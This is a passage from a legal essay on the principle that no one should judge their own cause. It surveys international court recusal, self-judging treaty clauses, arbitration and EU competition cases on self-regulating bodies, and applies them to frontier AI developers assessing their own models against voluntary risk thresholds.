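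The Council could adopt a resolution defining "dispute" and "party", but the permanent members have little reason to support one. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote and none has a veto, could adopt one instead. It would carry political weight but would not bind the Council. Article 27(3) is probably still law, but a permanent member that breaks it can expect little more than criticism.

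### Clauses that let a state decide for itself

States can also avoid being judged by using a self-judging clause, a treaty clause or reservation that lets a state decide for itself whether an exception applies. The best-known criticism of such clauses is Judge Lauterpacht's opinion in the International Court of Justice case *Norwegian Loans* (1957).

French investors held bonds that Norway and Norwegian banks had issued before the First World War. France claimed that the borrowers had to repay the bonds at their value in gold, and took Norway to the Court. France had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, except for matters within its national jurisdiction "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". Such acceptances are reciprocal, so Norway used France's exception against France, and the majority held that the Court could not hear the case. Neither side had challenged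 the exception's validity, so the majority did not rule on it.

Lauterpacht agreed that the Court had no jurisdiction, but for a different reason:

1. The Court's Statute says that the Court decides any dispute about its own jurisdiction.
2. Under the French exception, the government would decide instead, so the exception conflicts with the Statute.
3. A state that can determine for itself whether it has an obligation has not accepted a legal obligation at all.
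4. The exception was an essential part of France's acceptance, so the Court could not strike out the exception and keep the rest.

Conclusion: France's whole acceptance was invalid, and France could not sue on it.

Lauterpacht said that an instrument of this kind was not a legal instrument but "a declaration of a political principle and purpose". His argument also cast doubt on the American acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, because in 1946 Senator Connally had secured a similar exception for domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America". The Court has never adopted Lauterpacht's view. A practical objection to it is that governments forbidden to keep such exceptions might refuse to accept any court's jurisdiction.

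International courts have since taken a middle position. In *Djibouti v France* (2008), Djibouti had asked for the French investigation file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge found dead there in 1995. A treaty between the two countries let either refuse legal assistance if it "considers" that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents. France argued that it alone could make this decision.

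The International Court of Justice accepted that France had very wide discretion but held that France must use it in good faith. The Court did not substitute its own view of French security for France's. It found that the investigating judge's reasons fell within the exception, so France had been entitled to refuse. But another article of the treaty required a state to give reasons for refusing, and the Court found that France had broken that article by not giving its reasons to Djibouti.

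A World Trade Organization panel went further in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine complained that Russia was obstructing Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Central Asia. Russia relied on the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The exception lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". Russia said that no panel could review its decision.

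The panel held that the clause let Russia judge whether its measures were necessary, but that the panel would decide whether there was an emergency, because otherwise the list of circumstances would have no effect. It then asked whether Russia had identified its security interests in good faith and whether the measures were at least a plausible way to protect them. Russia won on the facts, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency. A country relying on an emergency further from armed conflict would have to explain its security interests in more detail.

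The United States took part in the case as a third party and rejected this approach. It argues that "which it considers" governs the whole exception, including whether an emergency exists, so a panel can only note that a country has invoked it. It also argues that governments never agreed to let trade panels second-guess their security decisions. A country that loses trade as a result could still seek compensation by another route in the trade rules. In 2022 other panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding no emergency in international relations that could justify them. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to a body that had been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because Washington had blocked the appointment of its judges.

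Under the American reading, the negotiators had little apparent reason to list the circumstances. Still, the United States has shown that a state can keep to its own interpretation after losing, at least where nobody can complete the appeal. This is the weakness Gross identified, and it has appeared in one of the most court-like systems states have created, whose members all accept its jurisdiction when they join.

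### Organizations that judge themselves

International organizations generally have immunity from national courts, so their employees usually can't sue them in the country where they work. Most organizations have internal appeals instead. In a typical system, the head of the agency dismisses an employee, who complains to an appeals board. The board hears the evidence and makes a recommendation. The head of the agency then decides whether to follow it.

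The UN Appeals Tribunal, which hears final appeals from staff of the UN and some related agencies, objected to this arrangement in *Dispert & Hoe* in October 2019. The case concerned the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. According to *The UNAT and the applicability of the principle* (Moro, 2020), the Tribunal held that the agency's Secretary-General could not be neutral because he was "both the employer's representative and the original decision-maker". The appeals board was neutral but only gave advice, so the Tribunal had no neutral decision to review.

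In 2020 the Tribunal applied the same reasoning to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's air transport agency. The agency's rules described its appeals board as a neutral first instance (the first body to decide a case), but the Tribunal held that this description did not bind it. It sent the case back to the board for a reasoned decision that would bind both sides. The World Meteorological Organization, which had the same problem, agreed to send its staff disputes to the UN's own first-level tribunal instead.

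Moro, a lawyer writing in a newsletter for international civil servants, calls the UN Appeals Tribunal's rulings revolutionary and says they rest on a general principle of law. But the Tribunal also had a written rule to apply. Article 2(10) of its Statute lets an agency use the Tribunal only if the agency has "a neutral first instance process" that produces a written decision with reasons. The maxim explains that requirement, but the Statute gave the Tribunal power to enforce it. The rulings' reach is also limited, because they do not bind the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears staff appeals from many other organizations. When Moro wrote, an employee was asking that tribunal to follow the same reasoning after an agency head had confirmed a dismissal against the advice of the appeals board.

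Chigara makes a similar complaint about the International Criminal Court. In 2015 South Africa let Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, leave the country even though the Court had issued warrants for his arrest. The Court's judges ruled in 2017 that South Africa had failed to cooperate. Chigara objects that the Court was both accuser and judge. He rejects the reply that the prosecutor and the judges are separate, on the ground that both act under the same treaty. That goes too far, since national prosecutors and judges often get their powers from the same constitution. His better point is that the judges were ruling on disobedience to their own court. But Article 87(7) of the treaty expressly gives them that power, and Chigara himself concludes that the remedy is to amend the treaty.

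### What this means for a voluntary AI commitment

The rule binds an international court or tribunal that has authority to decide a case. It also binds a political body or an agency to the extent that a treaty or statute says so. It can help interpret an unclear text, as it did in the Mosul dispute. States can limit the rule by agreement, though a court with jurisdiction may still insist on good faith. Where nobody has accepted an outside decision-maker, the rule is an argument about how states ought to behave, and no court can use it to overturn their decisions.

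Most voluntary AI commitments fall into this last group. Suppose several governments and frontier developers announce that nobody will release a model above a certain risk threshold, and leave each developer to decide whether its own model has crossed it. A critic can fairly say that the developers are judging their own case, but can't ask an international court to set aside a developer's finding. Lauterpacht's description of the French acceptance fits this announcement well, because the announcement states a political purpose and those who made it decide what it requires of them.

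A promise described as voluntary can still be legally binding. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly declaring that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Court relied on France's intention to be bound. A government that made an equally firm promise about AI might also bind itself, though another state would still need a court with jurisdiction to enforce it. The Court's reasoning concerned states, not companies, but a company that misleads customers or investors about its safety practices may be liable under national law.

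Drafters can write the rule into a commitment even if they are not ready to create a court. They could name an outside panel to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and let the developer address the panel but not vote. If governments insist on a security exception, as they commonly do in AI treaties, the text could require them to give written reasons for using it. The text would also need to specify who decides whether the exception applies. If the government concerned makes that decision, the panel may never rule on the models that matter most.

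## How do international courts and tribunals apply the rule to their own members?

Members of an outside panel that decided whether an AI model had crossed a threshold would have nationalities, former employers and published opinions that could raise doubts about their impartiality. International courts have dealt with this problem for a century in three ways. Exclusion removes a member who has an interest in the case. Balancing lets that member stay and adds someone from the other side. Disclosure requires members to report their interests so that others can object. The English cases relied mainly on exclusion, but the International Court of Justice, the main court for disputes between states, combines it with balancing.

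### Exclusion at the International Court of Justice

The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the fifteen judges of the International Court of Justice for nine-year terms. The Court's Statute requires judges to declare in open court that they will be impartial, and bars them from holding political office. Nawaf Salam, the Court's president, resigned in January 2025 to become prime minister of Lebanon.

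Article 17 bars a judge from any case in which he has already taken part, whether as a party's lawyer, as a member of another court or of a commission of enquiry, or "in any other capacity". The Court settles any doubt about whether the bar applies. Under Article 24, which is broader and vaguer, a judge who thinks he should not sit "for some special reason" tells the president, and the president can likewise raise the matter with a judge. If they disagree, the Court decides.

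International courts settle many questions of recusal in private, although the outcome can change the result of a case. In the *South West Africa* cases (1966), Ethiopia and Liberia challenged South Africa's rule over the territory that is now Namibia. Judge Muhammad Zafrulla Khan of Pakistan did not sit. He later said that the court's president, Percy Spender, had told him not to sit because Ethiopia and Liberia had once named him as their judge ad hoc, a judge whom a state chooses for a single case. The remaining judges split seven to seven, and Spender's casting vote defeated the claims.

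South Africa had also tried to exclude another judge from that case, apparently because of positions he had taken at the UN for his government. The Court refused by eight votes to six after a closed hearing.

The same issue came up in the *Namibia* advisory opinion (1971). The Security Council had asked about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, and South Africa objected to three judges who had dealt with the subject as diplomats at the UN. One had helped to draft a Council resolution about the trial of 37 South West Africans. The UNFCCC Compliance Committee's *Summary of relevant case law on conflict of interest* (2010), a briefing paper from a UN climate body, records that the Court rejected two objections unanimously and the third by ten votes to four. The Court did not think that speaking for a government at the UN amounted to taking part in the case,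 and it noted that earlier judges had interpreted texts they had helped to write. South Africa then asked to appoint a judge ad hoc, who could have balanced the bench, but the Court refused that too.

### Judge Elaraby and Judge Robertson

In December 2003 the General Assembly asked the Court about the wall Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. Israel objected to Judge Nabil Elaraby, a former Egyptian diplomat. He had played a leading role in the Assembly session that made the request, and he had been legal adviser to Egypt's delegation at the Camp David peace talks in 1978. Israel also cited an interview about Israel that he had given an Egyptian newspaper in August 2001, shortly before he joined the Court.

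The Court rejected the objection by thirteen votes to one in January 2004, with Elaraby taking no part in the decision. It reasoned that he had acted as Egypt's representative, mostly many years before the wall became an issue, and had left the Assembly session before it took up the wall. It also found that he had expressed no opinion in the interview on the question before the Court. It concluded that he had therefore not "previously taken part" in the case.

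Judge Thomas Buergenthal dissented. He agreed that Elaraby's work as a diplomat did not disqualify him, because the views he expressed then were Egypt's. He considered the interview different because Elaraby had spoken for himself. Buergenthal accepted that Article 17 did not literally cover the interview, but he thought the article listed only the worst conflicts of interest. He described judicial ethics as "matters of perception and of sensibility to appearances", and thought any court must also ask whether a judge's statements create the impression that he has prejudged an issue, even if its statute doesn't mention this.

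Buergenthal's approach is closer than the majority's to the English test for apparent bias. The majority considered only whether Elaraby had taken part in the case, not how his opinions would look to a fair-minded observer. The majority had a practical reason for caution about disqualifying judges, since many people with the experience to sit on the Court have represented a government. But Buergenthal's distinction between official and personal statements would have allowed former diplomats to sit.

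Six weeks later, judges in another court excluded a colleague for what he had written. The UN and Sierra Leone had set up the Special Court for Sierra Leone to try people for crimes in the country's civil war. Its president, the British lawyer Geoffrey Robertson, had published a book describing widespread crimes by the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), a rebel group. Issa Sesay, one of the group's leaders, was awaiting trial, and his lawyers asked that Robertson be disqualified. Robertson did not step aside, so the other appeal judges decided the matter without him and barred him from cases involving the RUF. He stayed on the court, and the judges refused a further request from Sesay's lawyers to exclude him from decisions about the court's rules.

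*Judicial Independence in The Hague and Freetown* (2008) compares the two rulings and criticizes the one on Elaraby for not meeting stricter modern standards. Both judges had expressed opinions on an issue that their court would have to consider, although Elaraby had not discussed the wall and Robertson had not decided whether Sesay was personally responsible for any crime. The difference between the rulings might be justified because Sesay faced prison, while in Elaraby's case the Court was giving a non-binding legal opinion.

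In August 2025, while South Africa's genocide case against Israel was before the Court, Ugandan newspapers reported that Judge Julia Sebutinde of Uganda, then the Court's vice-president, had told a church congregation that the Lord was counting on her to stand on Israel's side. Critics called for her to withdraw. If the reports were accurate, the remark would not fall under Article 17 as the Court read it in Elaraby's case, because making a speech is not taking part in the proceedings, but Article 24 could cover it. The argument for her withdrawal would also be stronger than the argument for Elaraby's, because he gave his interview before he became a judge and before that case began.

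### Why national judges stay on the bench

Nationality gives a judge a more obvious connection to a party than a newspaper interview does, but Article 31 of the Statute does not treat it as a reason to withdraw. It works as follows:

- A judge who is a national of one of the parties keeps the right to sit.
- If only one party has a national on the bench, the other may choose a judge ad hoc.
- If neither party has one, each may choose a judge ad hoc.
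- Parties with the same interest count as one.

A judge ad hoc need not come from the state that chooses him. He makes the same declaration of impartiality as the other judges and has an equal vote. Articles 17 and 24 apply to him, so he can't sit in a case he has worked on. The Court also asks states not to choose anyone who has acted as a lawyer before it in the previous three years.

In *Dimes* and *Pinochet No 2*, a single judge's interest was enough to undo the decision. Article 31 instead accepts that one or two judges may lean towards a state and relies on the rest of the bench to decide. Suppose fourteen neutral judges split eight to six. If each party's judge votes for his own side, the result is nine to seven and the same party wins. If the fourteen were evenly divided, a single national could decide the case unless the other party had a judge ad hoc. The vote would then be eight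 all, and the president would have a casting vote. The Court's rules therefore stop a president from presiding when his own country is a party.

The jurists who drafted the first version of the Statute in 1920 knew that national judges might be biased. *Moving the International Court of Justice from Bilateralism* (Kirchmair, 2022) recounts their debate. Lord Phillimore of Britain wanted both sides to have a national on the bench, to protect their interests and explain their legal systems. Bernard Loder, who became the first president of the Permanent Court, objected that this was arbitration and not justice. He would let the parties send assessors, who would advise but not vote. Elihu Root of the United States answered that assessors would satisfy neither great powers nor small ones. Albert de Lapradelle of France predicted that national judges would always dissent from decisions against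 their own country. He thought they should withdraw until international justice had matured.

Phillimore's point about legal systems has not held up well. Buergenthal noted that states often choose distinguished foreigners as judges ad hoc, and that explaining a party's case is its lawyers' job. Phillimore's point about protecting the parties' interests is stronger. States can usually refuse to go to court, and they may be more willing to go if someone they trust will be in the room when the judges deliberate. That is a reason to have balancing, but it doesn't show that the judges are impartial.

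### How national judges vote

Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, tested the judges' impartiality statistically. They used 76 cases that the Court had decided on substantive questions between 1946 and March 2004. Each judge counted once per case, as voting either for the state that brought it or for the state defending it. The researchers did not try to work out who should have won. They assumed instead that an unbiased judge from a state would be no more likely to vote for it than an unbiased judge from anywhere else. Kirchmair reproduces their main figures:

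| Judges | Voted for the applicant | Voted for the respondent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent judges from that state | 15 of 18 (83%) | 34 of 38 (89%) |
| Judges ad hoc chosen by that state | 57 of 63 (90%) | 37 of 41 (90%) |
| Judges with no tie to either party | 648 of 1,277 (51%) | 629 of 1,277 (49%) |

Selection may explain part of the result for judges ad hoc, since a government can read a lawyer's work before choosing him. That explanation is weaker for permanent judges, who usually join the Court before the dispute reaches it, but they cast only 56 of the votes.

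A rival study by the lawyer Adam Smith, also from 2005, concluded that critics had exaggerated national bias. Smith covered nearly all the disputes between states that the Court had heard up to 2000 and included votes on procedure. He found that national judges sided with their own country 80 per cent of the time (89 per cent for judges ad hoc and 70 per cent for permanent judges). He argued that such votes do not prove bias, because a judge may have thought that his country was right. Kirchmair replies that the necessary comparison is with judges who had no tie to the parties, and who voted for each side about half the time. The two studies disagree more about interpretation than about the basic pattern.

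In *Impartiality and Bias at the International Court of Justice*, Hernández (2012), a former legal officer of the Court, objects to the whole approach. He finds no evidence that the judges systematically vote according to their preferences or take instructions from governments. He argues that legal training, professional reputation and loyalty to the Court also influence them, and that outsiders can only speculate about their motives because the judges deliberate in secret. This is a good answer to the claim that governments dictate the votes, but Posner and de Figueiredo did not make that claim, and said that the cause might be psychological or cultural. The test for apparent bias also does not require an objector to prove a motive.

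Ma and Guo's later *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* found that judges also favoured their home or appointing states in cases from 2005 to 2016, but because it covered only 18 cases, its results are better evidence about judges ad hoc than about permanent judges. Aharon Barak, whom Israel had appointed in the genocide case, was an exception in January 2024, when he voted for two of the Court's orders against Israel, on incitement and humanitarian aid. Sebutinde, who had no formal tie to Israel, voted against all of the Court's orders.

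Posner and de Figueiredo also found that judges favour states about as wealthy as their own. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, examined votes up to January 2023 on which the judges disagreed, and found that they divide along similar lines to their home countries in the General Assembly. Having a judge on each side might correct for bias based on nationality alone, but a judge ad hoc, who can offset only one colleague's vote, cannot correct for these wider leanings among several judges.

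The Marshall Islands' case against Britain over nuclear disarmament shows how this might matter. In 2016 the Court split eight to eight on whether there was a legal dispute for it to decide, and its French president's casting vote ended the case. Two scholars whom Kirchmair cites point out that six of the eight judges who found no dispute came from countries with nuclear weapons. The judges' legal reason was that Britain could not have known that the Marshall Islands had a dispute with it, and the voting pattern does not prove that this reason was insincere. But only one of the six was British, so appointing a judge ad hoc could not have balanced the other five.

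Balancing also requires two parties that can each supply a judge, and an individual who brings a complaint against a state cannot appoint a judge ad hoc. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2009 that a judge from the accused state must not hear such a complaint.

Kirchmair proposes that judges at the International Court of Justice should voluntarily step aside under Article 24 when their own country is a party to the case, and expects this to end the use of judges ad hoc as well. Article 31 seems to prevent that second result, because it lets a state with no national on the bench appoint a judge ad hoc. When the British judge Rosalyn Higgins withdrew from a case that Libya had brought over the Lockerbie bombing, Britain chose another British lawyer, Robert Jennings, to replace her. States would probably have to amend the Statute or agree not to use their right to appoint.

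### Arbitrators who judge their colleagues

In arbitration, the parties usually choose some of the judges. Mauritius began a case against Britain in 2010 over a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands, which both countries claimed. Britain appointed Christopher Greenwood, a British judge of the International Court of Justice, to the five-member tribunal. Mauritius challenged him because he had advised and represented the British government for many years. He had also recently helped choose the Foreign Office's new chief legal adviser.

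The other four arbitrators rejected the challenge in 2011. They based their standard on the practice of courts and tribunals that hear disputes between states, rather than on the standards for apparent bias used in commercial arbitration. Mauritius therefore had to prove justifiable grounds for doubting Greenwood's independence and impartiality in this case. His earlier work had not concerned the Chagos dispute, and the arbitrators did not think that helping with an appointment gave grounds for such doubts.

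In 2015 Greenwood and the other arbitrators all held that Britain had acted unlawfully in creating the reserve. But the tribunal refused, by three votes to two, to decide whether Britain was entitled to act as the islands' coastal state. Greenwood was in the majority, and Mauritius would have won that point if he had voted the other way. His vote does not prove that he was biased, and Britain would presumably have appointed someone else if Mauritius had succeeded in removing him.

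Whether the arbitrators chose the right standard depends partly on what one thinks arbitration is for. Mao (2019) argues in *Impartiality in International Adjudication* that the rules on impartiality vary with the functions and characteristics of each court or tribunal. Two governments that each choose an arbitrator have agreed to some balancing, so it is reasonable to tolerate connections that would disqualify a judge in a national court. It is less clear that this tolerance should extend to someone who has spent years as the appointing government's lawyer.

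Foreign investors who sue governments often use the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Most of its tribunals have a president and two other arbitrators, one chosen by each side. To remove an arbitrator, a party must show that he or she "manifestly" lacks the required qualities, including independent judgment. The other two arbitrators decide the challenge. If they disagree, or if the party challenges a majority of the tribunal, the president of the World Bank decides.

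This procedure keeps an arbitrator from ruling on himself, but his colleagues may be lenient because they have to go on working with him if the challenge fails, and because a strict ruling could be used against them in their next case. Lawyers generally count *Caratube v Kazakhstan* (2014) as the first ICSID case in which two arbitrators disqualified the third. He had sat in an earlier case against Kazakhstan that involved many of the same facts. Since 2022, arbitrators who feel unable to decide on a colleague can say so, and the challenge then goes to the World Bank's president.

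### Disclosure and the UNCITRAL code

A party can't challenge an interest it doesn't know about. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) therefore made disclosure central to the code of conduct for investment arbitrators that it adopted in 2023. Arbitrators must disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about their independence or impartiality, including financial, professional and close personal relationships with the parties in the past five years. They must update their disclosures during the case.

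The code also restricts double-hatting, which means sitting as an arbitrator in one case while acting as a lawyer or expert witness in another. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an arbitrator may not do this where the two cases involve the same government measures, the same or related parties, or the same treaty provisions. The ban continues after the arbitration for three years where the measures or parties overlap, and for one year where the treaty provisions do. An arbitrator might otherwise interpret a treaty in a way that helps a client in another case.

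Disclosure lets people with useful experience serve, but it relies on them to recognize and report their own conflicts. Under the code, failure to disclose does not in itself prove bias. The code binds arbitrators only where a treaty or the parties adopt it.

### The Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee

The climate body that compiled the summary of conflict cases had to apply similar ideas to technical questions. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialized countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions. The ten-member enforcement branch of the protocol's compliance committee decided whether those countries were measuring their emissions properly and keeping to their limits. In 2008 the branch found that Greece's system for estimating its emissions broke the rules, and it suspended Greece from emissions trading for several months.

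Governments nominated the members, some of whom were serving officials. But the members sat as individuals and swore to disclose any real or apparent conflict of interest and to stay out of the matter it affected. The UNFCCC Compliance Committee drew several points from the case law, including that judges are presumed impartial and that the appearance of bias matters. It also identified two questions about a member's other work: whether he did it as a government's representative, and whether he did it while serving as a member. The second question is more awkward for a serving official, whose employer has an interest in the outcome, than for Elaraby, who had left Egypt's service before he joined the Court.

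The Kyoto system also used exclusion and balancing. Expert teams checked each country's emissions figures before any case reached the enforcement branch, and no expert could be a national of the country under review. A decision by the branch needed three-quarters of its members, including majorities of both the members from industrialized countries and the rest. Either group could therefore block a decision, but it needed votes from the other to rule against a country.

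Canada, which was far above its emissions limit, announced in December 2011 that it would leave the protocol. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, before the committee could rule on whether it had kept to that limit.

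## Does the rule apply to writing rules as well as deciding cases?

The countries that the Kyoto compliance committee supervised had negotiated their own emissions limits. Their negotiators did not have to declare conflicts of interest as the committee's members did, even though many wanted lenient limits for their own countries. Lawyers explain the difference by distinguishing adjudication, which settles what a particular party did or is entitled to, from rule-making, which sets a standard for future conduct. If the rule against judging one's own case covers only adjudication, a frontier developer may set its own risk threshold, and the rule applies only when someone decides whether a model has crossed it.

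Roman law does not settle whether the rule applies to writing rules as well as deciding cases. The imperial decree of 376 said that nobody should *ius sibi dicere*. This can be translated as "lay down the law for himself", which could include writing rules, but *ius dicere* was the ordinary term for what a magistrate did in court.

### Why rule-makers usually get more freedom

Legislators pay taxes, own or rent homes and use hospitals, and voters often elect them to promote a particular interest. So a parliament could not work if it excluded every member with a stake in the laws it makes.

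A general law also gives some protection against its makers, because a legislator who raises income tax raises his own. Locke relied on this protection. He wanted lawmakers to go home after making laws and live under them, and he feared that people who both made and enforced the law would exempt themselves from it.

American courts also expect a rule-maker to have opinions about policy. In April 1978 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed to restrict television advertising aimed at children. Its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had already given his views on this in a speech, interviews and letters. Advertisers' associations asked him to withdraw, and when he refused they persuaded a trial court to disqualify him.

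The trial court had borrowed a strict test from a 1970 case about an earlier chairman, Paul Rand Dixon. Dixon had mocked newspapers for running advertisements that offered to turn charm-school students into airline hostesses. The Commission was then considering a charge over such advertisements against a school called Cinderella, and Dixon later took part in its ruling against the school. An appeals court overturned the ruling because a disinterested observer might conclude that Dixon had "in some measure" judged the case in advance.

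The same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused to apply this test to Pertschuk in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980) and allowed him to stay in the rule-making. It reasoned that adjudication concerns someone's past conduct and may end in a penalty, while in rule-making an agency draws conclusions about future policy from facts that are often not in dispute. An official therefore has to leave a rule-making only if there is strong proof of an "unalterably closed mind" about something the outcome depends on.

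This case helps opponents of extending the rule less than it first appears to, because Pertschuk had an opinion but no money at stake. American law is much stricter about financial interests. A federal criminal statute bars executive officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and the government's ethics rules apply this ban to regulations focused on a single industry, but not to broad policy. If Pertschuk had owned a breakfast cereal company, he could not normally have worked on the advertising rule.

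### Madison and the coal producers

James Madison thought that much legislation was adjudication on a larger scale. *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), his essay supporting the proposed US Constitution, applies the maxim that no man may judge his own cause with even greater force to groups. He describes many important laws as "so many judicial determinations" about the rights of large groups of citizens. A law on private debts, for example, decides a dispute between creditors and debtors, and both sit in the legislature. A majority that shifts taxes onto a minority reduces its own bill by the same amount.

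Madison accepted that the parties "must be, themselves the judges", and did not propose that interested legislators withdraw. He hoped instead that a large republic would contain so many competing interests that no single one could command a majority. His argument therefore extends the reason for the rule, but not the usual remedy, to legislation. His own remedy depends on the competing interests having votes, and the foreigners whom an AI model might harm have no vote in the country that regulates its developer.

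The Supreme Court went further where private competitors wrote the rules. A 1935 Act let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's soft coal fix maximum working hours for the whole industry, if representatives of most miners agreed. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Court struck this down, partly because Congress had exceeded its powers over commerce and partly because the Act let private people regulate competitors whose interests might be opposed to theirs. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". The majority would have had to follow the same limits, but hours that suit a large mine can ruin a small one. Four years later the Court upheld a new scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission decided whether to adopt them.

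*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned an eight-member state board, six of them practising dentists elected by other dentists. After dentists complained that shops and salons were whitening teeth cheaply, the board took the view that whitening was dentistry and, without making a formal rule, sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. The Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates can't share the state's immunity from competition law unless the state actively supervises it. So the dentists could keep regulating, and the producers in the second coal scheme could keep proposing prices, as long as public officials had real power to overrule them.

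### The telephone company that approved its rivals' telephones

A Belgian dispute over cheap telephones is a closer parallel to AI thresholds, because a single body wrote the technical specifications, tested products against them and sold its own products. That body was the Régie des Télégraphes et des Téléphones (RTT), a public enterprise that ran the telephone network. RTT supplied each subscriber's first telephone, but shops could compete with it to sell a second. Subscribers could connect only equipment that RTT had supplied or approved.

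GB-Inno-BM, a retailer, sold cheap imported telephones that RTT had not approved, without telling customers that they were not allowed to connect the phones to the network. RTT sued. The retailer argued that the approval procedure was unlawful because RTT, a competitor, ran it, and that sellers should therefore not have to warn customers about it. The Belgian court referred the question to the European Court of Justice, the highest court on the law of what is now the European Union.

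Before that court's judges decide a case, one of its Advocates General may advise them on how to rule. Darmon (1989), in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon*, started from the adage that nobody can be both judge and party, and asked whether a state may let a trader decide "whether products offered by other traders may compete with his own". He thought that it may. His main argument was this:

1. European law forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, but not to hold one.
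2. A company that approves its rivals' products may have more opportunity for abuse, but an opportunity is not an abuse.
3. To condemn the company for who it is, without proof of anything it did, would replace a law against misconduct with a law against suspected misconduct.

Darmon concluded that the approval power was lawful in itself and that only its misuse could break competition law. He also pointed out that RTT applied the same specifications to Belgian and foreign telephones, and he could not see why the same test would be a greater barrier to imports because of who ran it. He wanted any trader RTT turned down to be able to go to court, where experts could examine the technical reasons.

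The Court rejected his main argument in *RTT v GB-Inno-BM* (1991). It reasoned that fair competition requires equal opportunities for competitors, and that a company that sells telephones, writes the specifications for them and grants the approvals has an obvious advantage because it can determine at will which telephones reach the market. The retailer did not have to show that RTT had treated anyone unfairly, just as the House of Lords in *Dimes* had not required proof that Lord Cottenham's shares influenced him. The Court held that a body independent of every competitor should write the specifications, monitor compliance and grant approval.

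Darmon's objection is serious, since the Court did condemn an arrangement for what it made possible. But his remedy works better against bad decisions than against bad specifications. A manufacturer can show in court that its telephone meets the published specification. It will find it much harder to prove that RTT chose that specification because it would cost rivals the most to meet, when others would protect the network equally well.

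The Court was more lenient two years later about Belgian radio equipment. The same enterprise granted approvals, but a minister set the technical requirements. In *Procureur du Roi v Jean-Marie Lagauche and others* (1993), the judges accepted this under the rules on free movement of goods, provided that applicants could challenge a refusal in court. European legislation on telecommunications equipment is stricter. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2008/63/EC* (2008) bars competitors from monitoring how the specifications are applied.

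### Motorcycles, skating and football

The next cases came from sport, where the bodies that write the rules often also make money from events. In 2000 MOTOE, a Greek association, applied to the government for permission to hold motorcycle races. Greek law required the consent of ELPA, an automobile club that organized races itself and signed sponsorship and insurance contracts for them. ELPA did not consent, so the government did not authorize the races, and MOTOE sued the state for 5 million drachmas.

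In *Motosykletistiki Omospondia Ellados NPID (MOTOE) v Elliniko Dimosio* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that ELPA's non-profit status did not exempt it from competition law. The Court applied its reasoning from the telephone case that a body that runs races should not also control who else may run them, unless restrictions, obligations and review limit that power. Greek law set no such limits, and MOTOE did not need to show that ELPA had acted out of self-interest.

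Greece had given ELPA its power by statute, whereas the International Skating Union, a private federation, had written its own rules. It required organizers to get its approval for international competitions and threatened skaters who entered unapproved ones with severe penalties, at one time including a lifetime ban. Two Dutch speed skaters complained. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice held in *The rules of the International Skating Union on the prior authorisation* (2023) that the rules were unlawful because nothing in them guaranteed that the union would use its power transparently, objectively and proportionately.

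The skating judgment also dealt with appeals. Disputes went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Switzerland, outside the European Union, and the judges insisted on effective review by courts able to apply European competition law. Duval, a sports law scholar at the Asser Institute, considers this one of the most consequential and least noticed findings in that day's rulings on sport.

The best-known of those rulings concerned the European Super League, a competition that twelve leading football clubs announced in 2021. FIFA and UEFA, the world and European governing bodies, organize and sell their own competitions. Their statutes barred anyone from starting a new international club competition without their approval, and let them exclude clubs and players who joined an unapproved one. The company behind the Super League challenged these rules in a Madrid court, which asked the European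 court for guidance.

The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023) accepts that football needs common rules and a shared calendar, so requiring approval for new competitions is legitimate in principle. But a body that can shut out its competitors has a conflict of interest. It must follow criteria that are "transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory", publish them before using them, and accept review. The judges thought these safeguards "all the more necessary" where an organization gave itself the power, as FIFA and UEFA had. The theoretical possibility of starting a league outside their system was no defence, because in practice they controlled access to the clubs and players.

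EU Law Analysis' *The treatment of governing bodies in sport as 'gatekeepers'* (2024) stresses that the Court ruled mainly on the approval rules, not on whether the Super League should go ahead. The Court left the final decision on the rules to the Madrid court, which ruled against FIFA and UEFA in 2024.

The sports cases are milder than the telephone case, because RTT had to stop writing specifications, while FIFA and UEFA could keep making rules if they published criteria and accepted review. One explanation is that an independent office can test telephones fairly easily, whereas somebody close to football has to arrange its calendar. But publishing criteria mainly restrains how a body applies them. A governing body can still write criteria that its own competitions meet easily and a newcomer can't.

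### What decides the cases

These courts applied the rule to adjudication and to some, but not all, rule-making. Four features explain most of the results.

- **How general the rule is.** A tax on a whole country is unlike a specification that affects only a few telephone importers. As the affected group shrinks, writing a rule becomes more like deciding a dispute. The US Constitution recognizes the extreme case by forbidding Congress to pass a law that convicts a particular person of a crime.
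- **Whether the maker bears its burden.** RTT's specifications looked general, but equipment that RTT supplied did not need its approval. The coal producers would have worked under their own limits, but could choose limits that hurt them less than their rivals.
- **Whether outsiders bear the harm.** Neither MOTOE nor the retailer had any part in writing the rules that kept them out.
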